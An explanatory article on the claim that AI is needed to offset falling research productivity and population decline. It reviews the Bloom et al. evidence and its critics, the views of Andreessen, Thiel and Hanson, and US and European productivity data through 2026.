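# Research stagnation and population decline as arguments that civilization needs AI

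## What is the argument that civilization needs AI?

Some economists, investors and futurists hold that civilization cannot keep advancing without artificial intelligence. They start from the theory of economic growth, which holds that people in rich countries live far better than their ancestors did because earlier generations found better ways of doing things. They argue that such discoveries are now under threat because each one takes more research than it used to, and the populations that produce researchers will soon begin to shrink. Machines able to do research could make up the shortfall. They conclude that anyone who proposes to slow AI down, for safety or any other reason, should take into account the risk that civilization will stall.

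### The economics behind it

Economists usually track living standards by output per person, which is everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population. It can rise because workers have more machines and buildings, or because people have learned to produce more with the same workers and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the second cause. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so if a country uses 10 percent more of both and produces 12 percent more, its TFP rises by a little under 2 percent. TFP growth is the usual measure of technological progress, though a rough one, since it includes the effect of anything that changes output apart from the measured inputs.

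Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research input, which is the effective amount of research work that people or machines do. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year with a million researchers, and a generation later it still improves by 1 percent a year, but with two million. Research productivity has halved even though progress has not slowed.

Population matters to the argument because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Any number of factories can use the same vaccine formula, for example. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, models this in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) as Y = A^σ N, where Y is total output, A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Dividing both sides by N gives output per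 person as A^σ, which depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. With machines, by contrast, doubling the population without building more leaves each person with half as many. One more researcher can therefore raise everybody's income by adding to the stock of ideas. Since ideas cross borders, Jones takes the relevant population for any country to be that of all the idea-creating countries together.

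The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates held throughout her life. Replacement fertility is the rate at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking. It is slightly above two because some children die before they have children. At a rate of 1.5, without migration, each generation is roughly 70 percent as large as the one before. The population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, while large earlier generations are still alive.

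### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in January 2026 that without AI "we'd be in a panic right now" about the economy (*Marc Andreessen*, 2026). The reason he gives is depopulation. With fewer people and no new technology, he argues, the economy shrinks, no new fields open up and consumer demand dries up. The episode's opening clip runs the panic line straight into a remark about 50 years of very slow technological change, but he made that remark a few minutes earlier in the conversation. He treats slow progress as background, estimating that American productivity growth has run at about half its pace of 1940 to 1970 and a third of its pace of 1870 to 1940. He concludes that the timing of AI has worked out "miraculously well".

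Two cautions apply to this version. Rachitsky's summary of the Lenny's Podcast episode *Marc Andreessen* includes the phrase "declining productivity", but Andreessen claims that productivity has kept rising, only more slowly. Also, an economy that shrinks along with its population need not make anyone poorer. If population and output both fall by a fifth, output per person stays the same.

Andreessen (2023) gave more of the reasoning in an earlier essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because developed societies are losing people and resources are limited, he concluded that growth must come from technology. He added that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum conflict and eventually collapses. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", but he was referring to deaths that better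 medicine or safer cars would prevent, so that claim doesn't depend on population decline.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, bases his case for AI on slow progress rather than falling births. Since 2011 he has argued publicly that technology outside computing has advanced much more slowly since about 1970. In June 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that the alternative to trying AI was "total stagnation". New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) reproduces extracts of the conversation in which Thiel calls AI "the only thing we have" and compares it with the internet of the late 1990s, which he credits with perhaps one percentage point of extra GDP growth a year for ten to fifteen years. "I'm not sure it's enough to really end the stagnation," he says, because the world has had plenty of smart people and things got stuck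 anyway, so a shortage of intelligence may not be the problem.

Thiel illustrated the slowdown with a calculation in a 2026 interview with The Salient, a student publication at Harvard. Universities produce around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science still moves as fast as it did then, he reasons, the average scientist must be 99 percent less productive. This is research productivity in the sense above, with PhDs as a crude proxy for research input, and he assumes equal progress only for the sake of argument. He thinks the cause is more likely cultural than a shortage of easy discoveries in nature. In his view, scientists and their funders became risk-averse, and regulators made new drugs and reactors very hard to approve. If Thiel is right, reform could revive progress without AI, and discoveries made by AI would face the same regulatory delays. Andreessen, who debated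 against Thiel's thesis in 2013, now gives it much more credit and therefore expects AI to change the economy gradually.

The economist Robin Hanson connects population most directly with AI policy. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that innovation keeps pace with the size of the world economy, so a falling population would eventually bring innovation close to a halt, plausibly for centuries. He estimates that less than roughly 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation at familiar rates remains before then. If human-level AI becomes cheap enough in time, machines could replace the missing people and the economy would keep growing. Hanson calls this a deadline, doubts that it will be easy to meet, and says that deliberately slowing AI makes it harder.

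Jones's model gives the argument most of its theoretical backing, but he is more reserved than the people who make it. He finds that in standard growth models, living standards level off as the population shrinks, which he calls the Empty Planet result, but he writes that his results are "not a forecast". In his conclusion, he lists automation and AI as one possible way to escape the result, along with an end to mortality and the evolutionary spread of high-fertility groups.

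### A shortage of workers is a different problem

Much of what people say about AI and population concerns workers and barely mentions researchers. Andreessen discusses both, and at one point in *Marc Andreessen* he says that we need machines to do the jobs that a depopulating planet will have nobody to do. J.T. Young based his whole case on workers in an April 2026 RealClearMarkets article opposing a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause AI development. He cites the Congressional Budget Office, which counts 2.8 Americans aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or older in 2025 and projects 2.2 by 2055. He argues that fewer workers will have to produce far more, and that AI might let them do so.

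That gap is easy to overstate. Suppose, crudely, that everyone in the younger group works, nobody in the older group does, and both groups consume the same amount per person. Output per adult then falls by about 7 percent over the thirty years if output per worker doesn't change, and a little under a quarter of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year would offset the fall. Pensions and care are harder problems. If pensions keep pace with wages, the share of each worker's pay that goes to them has to rise by more than a quarter, however productive workers become, and old people need more care than this calculation allows for.

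Public debt adds to the need for productivity growth. In a column carried by Gulf Today in May 2026, an economist sees "only one hope" for American public finances, a surge in productivity. The economist estimates that productivity must grow by 2.5 to 3 percent a year, compared with an average of 2 percent over the 150 years since electrification began, and notes that net interest alone could reach 5.4 percent of GDP by 2055. American labour productivity rose by 2.1 percent in the year before the column appeared, with faster growth in the last quarter, but the economist is unsure whether AI contributed, since a smaller labour force after a fall in immigration could also explain the rise.

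A shortage of workers calls for automation, such as software that handles claims, robots that lift patients and vehicles that drive themselves, none of which depends on AI that can do research. The shortage lowers the level of output per person, whereas a shortage of ideas lowers the growth rate. A country can respond to a shortage of workers with existing machines, later retirement or more immigration, but existing machines cannot fix a shortage of ideas. A pause in building more capable AI would still let businesses install the systems that already exist, so the labour-shortage argument counts against a pause only to the extent that today's technology cannot do the jobs in question.

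### The premises

With the workers set aside, the argument about ideas runs as follows.

1. New ideas drive growth in living standards over the long run.
2. Each further gain takes more research than the one before.
3. The supply of human researchers will stop growing and then shrink.
4. AI can do research in place of people.
5. Nothing else can fill the gap in time.
6. A stalled civilization is a grave loss.

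The conclusion is that delaying AI costs more than it seems.

Nobody quoted above defends all six premises in this form. Thiel's case rests on something like the second and sixth. Hanson's rests on the first, third and fifth, and he treats the fourth as a hope. Several of the premises can be tested by measurement, especially the second and third, but the sixth is a value judgement that productivity data can't settle.

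The argument needs only one of the second and third premises to be true. If ideas get harder to find, growth keeps slowing even if the number of researchers stays constant. If ideas don't get harder to find but the number of researchers falls towards zero, growth still dies away. Jones derives the Empty Planet result both with and without the assumption that ideas get harder to find. If both premises are true, growth slows sooner and living standards level off at a lower point. Neither premise implies that people will become poorer than they are now, because a smaller population keeps the ideas it inherited unless it forgets them. "Stagnation" in this argument means very slow or no growth in technology and income per person. Concluding that stagnation leads to collapse requires a further claim about how societies behave when growth stops. Andreessen makes that claim, and Thiel makes a milder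 version of it, pointing out that budgets and student debts presuppose growth.

### Would help, is necessary, is urgent

Writers on this subject tend to slide between three conclusions that need different premises.

The claim that AI would help is the easiest to support. It requires the first and fourth premises, plus the modest assumption that more growth is better than less. It would hold even if fertility were three children per woman. Thiel's comparison with the internet shows that he accepts at least this claim, and a critic who rejects every claim about stagnation can accept it too.

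The claim that AI is necessary concerns what economists would call the baseline path, the course that income, population and technology would take if advanced AI never arrived. The argument for it requires the first premise, at least one of the second and third, the fourth, and above all the fifth. One adequate substitute for AI would defeat the argument, whether that is a recovery in births, many more scientists from countries that now train few, or the regulatory reform that Thiel's own diagnosis suggests. The sixth premise is needed to get from "growth would stop" to "civilization needs AI". AI could be necessary and still fail, so Thiel can consistently believe that it is the only thing we have and that it will not be enough.

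The six premises do not establish that the need for AI is urgent, which is the conclusion that bears on policy. Their only reference to timing is the phrase "in time" in the fifth. To establish urgency, the argument also needs a premise that the losses will begin, or become irreversible, during the delay under discussion. Hanson's deadline is an attempt to supply that premise.

How much the argument depends on that extra premise varies with the kind of delay. A permanent halt means advanced AI is never built, whether by choice or because people lose the capacity to build it. If civilization needs AI, that is enough to argue against a permanent halt, since civilization would never get what it needed AI for. A temporary delay postpones frontier AI by a stated number of years, after which development resumes. If the delay lasts five years and researchers are still plentiful when it ends, everyone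 waits five years longer for whatever AI brings. That is a real loss, but it would also occur with a growing population. Stagnation and population decline add to it only if conditions worsen enough during those five years to matter, or if the delay pushes AI past the last date at which a shrinking world could still have built it.

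## Is research becoming less productive?

Most of the evidence that each gain takes more research than the one before comes from a single project. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared the pace of improvement in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole American economy with the amount of research behind it. Research productivity had fallen in nearly every case, usually by a lot. Jones also derived the Empty Planet result. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version of the paper in 2020, and people who worry about stagnation often cite it. Critics have attacked its choice of cases, definition of an idea and use of total factor productivity, with some success.

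### How the measurement works

Measuring research productivity requires the growth rate and the research input, and the input is harder to determine. Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of university-educated men, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. They use wages rather than consumer prices because researchers' pay rises as an economy grows, so a laboratory with a constant staff needs a growing budget. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less.

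Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. They treated this as a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, from 1971 to 2014. To measure research input, they added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They counted only a share of the R&D budget of conglomerates such as IBM, based on how many of each company's patents concerned semiconductors. After they divided by wages, the total had risen 18-fold.

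With research input in 1971 set at 1, research productivity fell from 35 (35 divided by 1) that year to just under 2 (35 divided by 18) in 2014. That is an average fall of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving roughly every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) give the same result in the published version, writing that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

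The factor of 18 depends on which R&D is counted. If every firm's budget is scaled down to its share of semiconductor patents, the increase is only 8-fold, and a broader count gives 26-fold. Intel's own R&D rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is a poor measure of the industry's.

### The other cases

The table gives selected results from Bloom and colleagues. The last column shows how long research productivity takes to halve at its average rate of decline.

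| Case | Period | Rise in research input | Change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | fell 12-fold | 11 |
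| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | – |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold | 10 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | fell 9-fold | 6 |

For crop yields, the measured decline in research productivity depends heavily on which research is counted. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year, while spending on breeding better corn seed rose enormously. Research on pesticides and herbicides also raises yields, but it grew more slowly. Including it makes the decline much less steep and turns it into a rise for cotton.

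In medicine, the economists count years of life saved rather than percentage gains, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. They measure research input by the number of published papers or clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell almost fivefold when measured per trial but only 1.2-fold when measured per paper.

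The company data cover a broader range of industries but are less precise. The economists measured output as growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, and found that research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms. They excluded decades in which a firm shrank, arguing that innovation cannot explain negative growth, but the result holds when they include those firms and assign them growth of 1 percent. A more serious worry is that a successful company grows faster in percentage terms when it is young than it does thirty years later, regardless of its research, so some of the measured fall may only reflect firms getting older.

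Research productivity could fall in every field without falling across the economy if people keep opening new fields as old ones run dry, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors. The case studies can't rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues also divided TFP growth in each decade by national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but includes software, books, music and films. By this measure, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that rate, the United States has to double its research every 13 years to keep growth constant.

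The 13-year figure is imprecise. In their online appendix, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) divided spending by GDP per person instead of wages and got a halving time of 16 years. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the output of ideas, the halving time rises to about 17 years under the assumption they tested. Neither adjustment comes close to eliminating the decline in research productivity.

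### Why growth did not collapse

The American economy kept growing throughout the 41-fold fall in research productivity because research input rose by 4.3 percent a year, nearly offsetting the 5.1 percent annual fall in productivity. Slower TFP growth, the subject of the next section, accounts for less than a factor of two of the 41, and the increase in research accounts for the rest. Steady growth therefore depended on continually adding researchers, which is why the size of the future research workforce matters so much to the argument for AI.

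This also explains why research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though chips improved faster than anything else in the sample. Bloom and colleagues compare the decline with the progress made. Research productivity in chips fell by about 0.2 percent for every 1 percent gain in transistor density, while research productivity in the whole economy fell by more than 3 percent for every 1 percent gain in TFP. By that standard, chips are the field where returns diminish least. Research productivity there dropped quickly because strong demand for better chips kept companies spending heavily on research, which used up the available improvements sooner.

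So the halving time depends on how fast research grows. If research grew more slowly, discoveries would come more slowly and research productivity would probably fall more slowly too, but economic growth would still be lower.

### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Apart from the medical cases, all of this evidence measures progress in percentages. The economists define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage growth rate. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

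Measured research productivity depends heavily on the choice of metric. Suppose ten researchers add 2 bushels an acre to a crop's yield every year. When the yield is 100 bushels, that is growth of 2 percent. When it reaches 200, the same 2 bushels are growth of 1 percent, so research productivity measured by percentage growth has halved, even though the researchers add as much each year as before. An OECD account describes this choice of metric as central to the debate.

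Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that the same data can show research productivity falling or rising, depending on how output is measured. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. They also object that Bloom et al. measure medical progress in years of life but crop progress in percentages, even though life expectancy and crop yields have both risen roughly linearly. They argue that choosing the measure to fit the historical trend guarantees a finding of constant output, so any growth in research must appear as falling productivity.

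Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb wrote a reply, which the critics printed with their essay, saying that ideas have no natural unit. They said they study exponential growth because it has raised living standards. They added that if even linear progress takes exponentially growing research, exponential progress must be getting harder.

Guzey and his co-authors observe that crop yields and American TFP have both risen in roughly straight lines, by the same absolute amount each year. But research input grew over the same period. Corn breeding had 23 times as much research input in 2009 as in 1969, but yields rose by about as many bushels a year, so the bushels gained per unit of research fell steeply. American TFP gains per unit of research fell too. Measuring growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages makes the decline in research productivity smaller in these cases but doesn't reverse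 it. It reverses the decline only for chips, where absolute amounts are a poor measure. A thousand extra transistors would have increased the transistor count of Intel's 8008 processor, which had 3,500, by more than a quarter, but would make no noticeable difference to a modern chip.

### Could the decline be an error?

Guzey and colleagues also show that four assumptions could eliminate the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the fall to 8-fold, as the original economists had already found. If half of that research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the fall is 4-fold. If the typical researcher has fallen from the top 0.25 percent of ability to the top 0.75 percent because the most gifted people went into software, that could account for the remaining factor of 4. And if older, more bureaucratic companies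 make researchers half as effective, ideas have become twice as easy to find.

They call this a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed per doubling stayed constant. The last two assumptions would also change the explanation for the decline without showing that it didn't happen. If companies became sluggish or lost their best people, a given number of researchers really did achieve less.

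They object to the national figure on the grounds that TFP tracks innovation badly. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. TFP also falls in recessions and largely misses free products such as Wikipedia. These are good reasons to distrust the figure for a single decade, but the measurement error would have to be very large to account for a 41-fold fall in research productivity. If the statistics missed half of all recent technological progress and none of the progress of the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

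The critics have a stronger case when they say that the case studies can't settle the general question. Bloom conceded in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that individual areas obviously slow down, and that what matters is whether enough new fields appear. The national data are the only evidence on that. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that even these data don't rule out another explanation, in which all the growth in research might have gone into improving existing products while a small, constant group kept opening new fields as productively as ever. They think this unlikely, since a growing population would normally put more people into that work as well.

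### Evidence from patents

Bloom and his co-authors infer the supply of ideas from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues instead tried to count ideas, using patents. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, then examined the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth.

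The first step, turning research spending into patents, has held up well. Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose between 1977 and 2017 across all firms. So did two measures meant to capture quality: citations from other firms' patents, and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent tended to get about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 4.8 percent more. Fort and her co-authors caution that these estimates are not causal. After allowing for research spending, they found a statistically significant decline common to all firms in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

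Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from the choice of firms. Bloom and his co-authors used companies listed on the stock market, where patents per R&D dollar did fall. But listed companies account for a shrinking share of patents, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent by the 2010s as information and professional services took their place. Studies confined to manufacturers or listed firms therefore miss a growing share of American inventions. Even within manufacturing, though, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the returns to R&D rose sharply between 1976 and 2018.

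Growth slowed at the second step. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and Fort and colleagues find that this link did not weaken. But the growth that firms had in common, regardless of their own patents, declined, especially after 2002. Regulation or weaker competition might explain the decline. Fort and colleagues also raise the possibility that each firm gains less from other firms' discoveries than it used to. If that is the cause, their result is much closer to Bloom's, because growth theory values ideas largely for their benefits to people other than the inventor.

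Rising patents per dollar also prove less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a country has 1,000 useful ideas and its researchers find 50 more a year, which is growth of 5 percent. When the stock reaches 2,000, the same researchers would need to find 100 a year to keep up that rate. If they find 70, each of them produces 40 percent more ideas than before, but the stock grows by only 3.5 percent. Exponential growth can therefore become harder to sustain even as individual ideas become easier to find, so the two papers could both be right. Patents are also a doubtful measure of ideas, since firms keep some inventions secret and unpatented ideas may be the ones becoming harder to find, as Fort and her co-authors acknowledge.

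### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Research productivity might also fall as the research profession grows. When few people work in science, they are likely to be those with the greatest talent for it. As the profession expands, the people who join are a little less suited to the work, so average ability falls even if discoveries are no harder to make. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, built this career choice into a growth model and estimated it from the distribution of earnings in research and other work. They conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially, and that this accounts for a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

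Dividing R&D spending by wages is meant to count weaker researchers for less, since they should earn less, but this works only if pay closely follows ability. Guzey and colleagues offer Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as a counterexample. In 1976 he earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, about 1.2 times the average for a man with a degree, but he was surely worth more than 1.2 average engineers.

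Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because the share of the workforce in research cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, the average researcher stops getting worse, and the permanent difficulty of finding ideas is milder than the raw trend implies. But the rising share also helped keep growth steady, and that contribution ends when the share levels off.

### Are discoveries less disruptive?

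A separate claim is that research is becoming less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index based on citations. The index is based on the idea that truly new work makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite the new work and stop citing what came before.

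A paper's score is based on all the later works, usually within five years, that cite either the paper or anything in its reference list. The score is the number that cite only the paper, minus the number that cite both it and any of its references, divided by the total. If 10 later works cite only the paper, 4 cite it together with its references, and 6 cite only the references, the score is 10 minus 4, divided by 20, or 0.3. Scores range from −1, for a paper that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, though the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant.

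Vincent Holst and co-authors objected in 2024 that missing data create much of the trend. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, no later work can be counted as citing those references, and the paper above would score 14 out of 14, the maximum of 1. Such gaps are much more common in records of older papers, so early averages come out too high. When they removed works with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk answered in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains without those works, including in the critics' own regression. They added that the critics had used a database with many more such gaps.

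Both sides can be right, since a much smaller decline can still be statistically significant, but the dispute casts doubt on the original 90 percent figure. Citation habits also distort the index. As reference lists grow longer, later works have more chances to cite a paper alongside its sources, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its merits. And a discovery that builds on earlier work may raise living standards as much as one that replaces it. The index therefore adds little to the case that research has become less productive.

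### Nature, institutions or measurement

The central finding holds in a narrower form. A unit of research in the United States is now associated with much less percentage growth in measured productivity than it was in the 1930s, and no critic has shown otherwise. Fort and colleagues find the same pattern in their own data, where research inputs have tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. The exact rate of decline is uncertain, and the finding doesn't show that clever ideas in the everyday sense are running out.

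Measurement errors explain some of the decline, but probably not most of it, because they would have to be very large. It is harder to tell whether the rest comes from the nature of discovery or from institutions. Discovery may get harder because people make the easy discoveries first, and later researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones showing that inventors file their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams than they used to. Alternatively, organisations may waste more of the research effort. Bloom and colleagues also mention established companies that use R&D to defend their market position, and a decline in publicly funded basic research. Thiel also blames institutions, citing risk-averse funders and slow regulators.

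Chip design, corn breeding and heart research do not share the same regulators and funders, yet research productivity has fallen steeply in all three. This favours the view that discoveries are naturally getting harder to make over the view that institutions are at fault. The record in new drugs gives some support to the institutional explanation. Research productivity there had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but by 2014 the total fall was only 5-fold, which is hard to explain if chemists had simply used up the good molecules. Better tools or better management can evidently reverse some of the decline. Most likely both causes are at work, and the existing data are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

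A third possibility is that researchers find ideas as readily as ever, but Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that those ideas may have become harder to sell. This would matter more to the argument about AI than whether nature or bad management is to blame. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, contrasts the two cases. If growth is slow because each researcher achieves less, adding many AI researchers is the obvious remedy, but if the bottleneck lies between discovery and use, many of the extra ideas would be held up there too.

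## Has economic and technological progress slowed?

American productivity has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the 25 years after the Second World War, except during a revival that began in the mid-1990s and lasted about a decade. Growth has picked up a little since 2019. Economists mostly accept this record but disagree about what caused the slowdown, and AI could remedy only some of the causes they propose.

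### The American record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes official figures for TFP and labour productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it also rises when workers get better equipment or training. The table shows the average annual percentage growth of both measures for private businesses outside farming. The figures come from the BLS publications *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, *MFP, output, and combined inputs* (MFP, or multifactor productivity, is an older name for TFP) and *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The earliest labour productivity figures also include government enterprises.

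| Era | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-century | 2.8 (1947–73) | 1.7 (1948–60), 2.0 (1960–73) |
| First slowdown | 1.2 (1973–79), 1.4 (1979–90), 1.5 (1990–95) | 0.0 (1973–81), 0.7 (1981–97) |
| Revival | 2.5 (1995–2000), 3.0 (2000–05) | 1.7 (1997–2005) |
| Second slowdown | 1.5 (2007–19) | 0.4 (2005–18) |
| Since 2019 | 2.2 (2019–25) | 1.0 (2019–25) |

At 2 percent a year, TFP doubles in 35 years. At 0.4 percent, it takes more than 170.

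The second slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis cannot have started it. The BLS's *Labor productivity growth* shows annual growth falling from 2.2 percent in 2005 to 1.1 percent in 2006. The weakest years came after the crisis, with growth averaging 0.8 percent from 2011 to 2018.

Part of the second slowdown reflects weak investment. The BLS economist Shawn Sprague attributed 34 percent of the fall in labour productivity growth to slower growth in capital per hour worked, according to a summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist, *the us productivity slowdown after 2005* (2021). Slower TFP growth accounted for most of the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2021) mentions another reading, in which growth returned to its 1974 to 1995 pace after the revival. On that reading, the revival was an exception to a slowdown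 that began about fifty years ago, as Thiel also dates it.

### Europe and Japan

After World War II, Western Europe and Japan grew faster than the United States because they were rebuilding and could adopt methods that American firms already used. Some slowing was inevitable as they caught up, but their growth fell below the old American pace. Productivity growth has been slow in all the major European economies since the mid-2000s, and Japan's output per hour has grown by roughly 1 percent a year or less.

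Gordon and Sayed (2019), in *The Industry Anatomy of the Transatlantic Productivity Growth Slowdown*, compared productivity growth by industry in the United States and the ten largest Western European economies. Because they treated Europe as following the American path with a lag, they measured the slowdown from 1950–72 in the United States and from 1972–95 in Europe. By 2005–15, productivity growth had fallen by about 1.7 percentage points in both, largely in the same industries. Causes specific to the United States, such as a particular law or court ruling, cannot easily explain the similar slowdown in Europe.

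### Has AI ended the slowdown?

The latest figures are better for labour productivity than for TFP. The BLS's *Productivity* page reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter means little, and the gain over the full year was 2.1 percent, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) notes. TFP growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The quarterly series in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows TFP rising by 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and machines, TFP fell by 0.4 percent.

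Heavy investment, such as in a new data centre, can raise output per hour even if TFP stays flat. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a burst of growth in late 2025 to business spending on AI. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and sustain growth well above its long-run average. He was describing a hope for the future, and his own economists have so far found little sign of it.

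*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, breaks the upturn down by industry. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, up from 1.2 percent in the 2010s, but the weakest industries, which together produce 64 percent of output, contributed nothing on balance. Industries that use more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but AI use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry added to the national upturn. Manufacturing added more than the information sector despite using less AI.

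It may be too early to tell whether the economy has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that it has, at 57 percent based on labour productivity but 21 percent based on TFP. The model gave similarly mixed results on data ending in 1997, when the last revival was under way.

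### Two percent a year for 150 years

Jones (2026), however, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it about 19-fold. If growth fell to 1 percent a year for fifteen years, income would end up 14 percent below the trend. That is a serious loss, but it would barely show on a chart covering a 19-fold rise. The 150-year average is therefore little evidence of whether growth was slow in the last twenty years.

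Income can also keep growing steadily while TFP slows, because it has other sources:

growth in income per person ≈ TFP growth + contribution of capital per hour + contribution of skills + growth in hours worked per person

In the 1990s, American labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.9 percent. Better equipment and a more skilled workforce accounted for the difference. From the 1970s, the large baby-boom generation reached working age and many more women took paid jobs. Hours worked per person rose as a result, which supported income while TFP growth was at its weakest.

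These supports are temporary. The share of people in work can't pass 100 percent, and years of schooling can't rise forever. Capital can add to growth for longer, but in the standard theory its long-run growth depends on technology. Long-run growth in income per person is then TFP growth divided by labour's share of income, conventionally about two thirds. TFP growth of 1.3 percent would sustain income growth of about 2 percent. The 0.6 percent that the BLS now reports for 2007–19 would sustain only 0.9 percent. If TFP growth stays that low, income growth will eventually fall below its 150-year trend.

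Jones instead notes that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years without visibly changing the long-run growth rate. A post on the blog Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI could be the next invention needed to maintain the trend. This is a more modest version of the claim that civilization needs AI, though the trend can't show that only AI could maintain it.

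### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Official statistics measure new products poorly and largely exclude free ones, so the apparent slowdown in growth may be a measurement error. This explanation works only if the error has grown over time. If the statistics understate growth by half a percentage point every year, living standards are rising faster than reported, but the slowdown is just as large.

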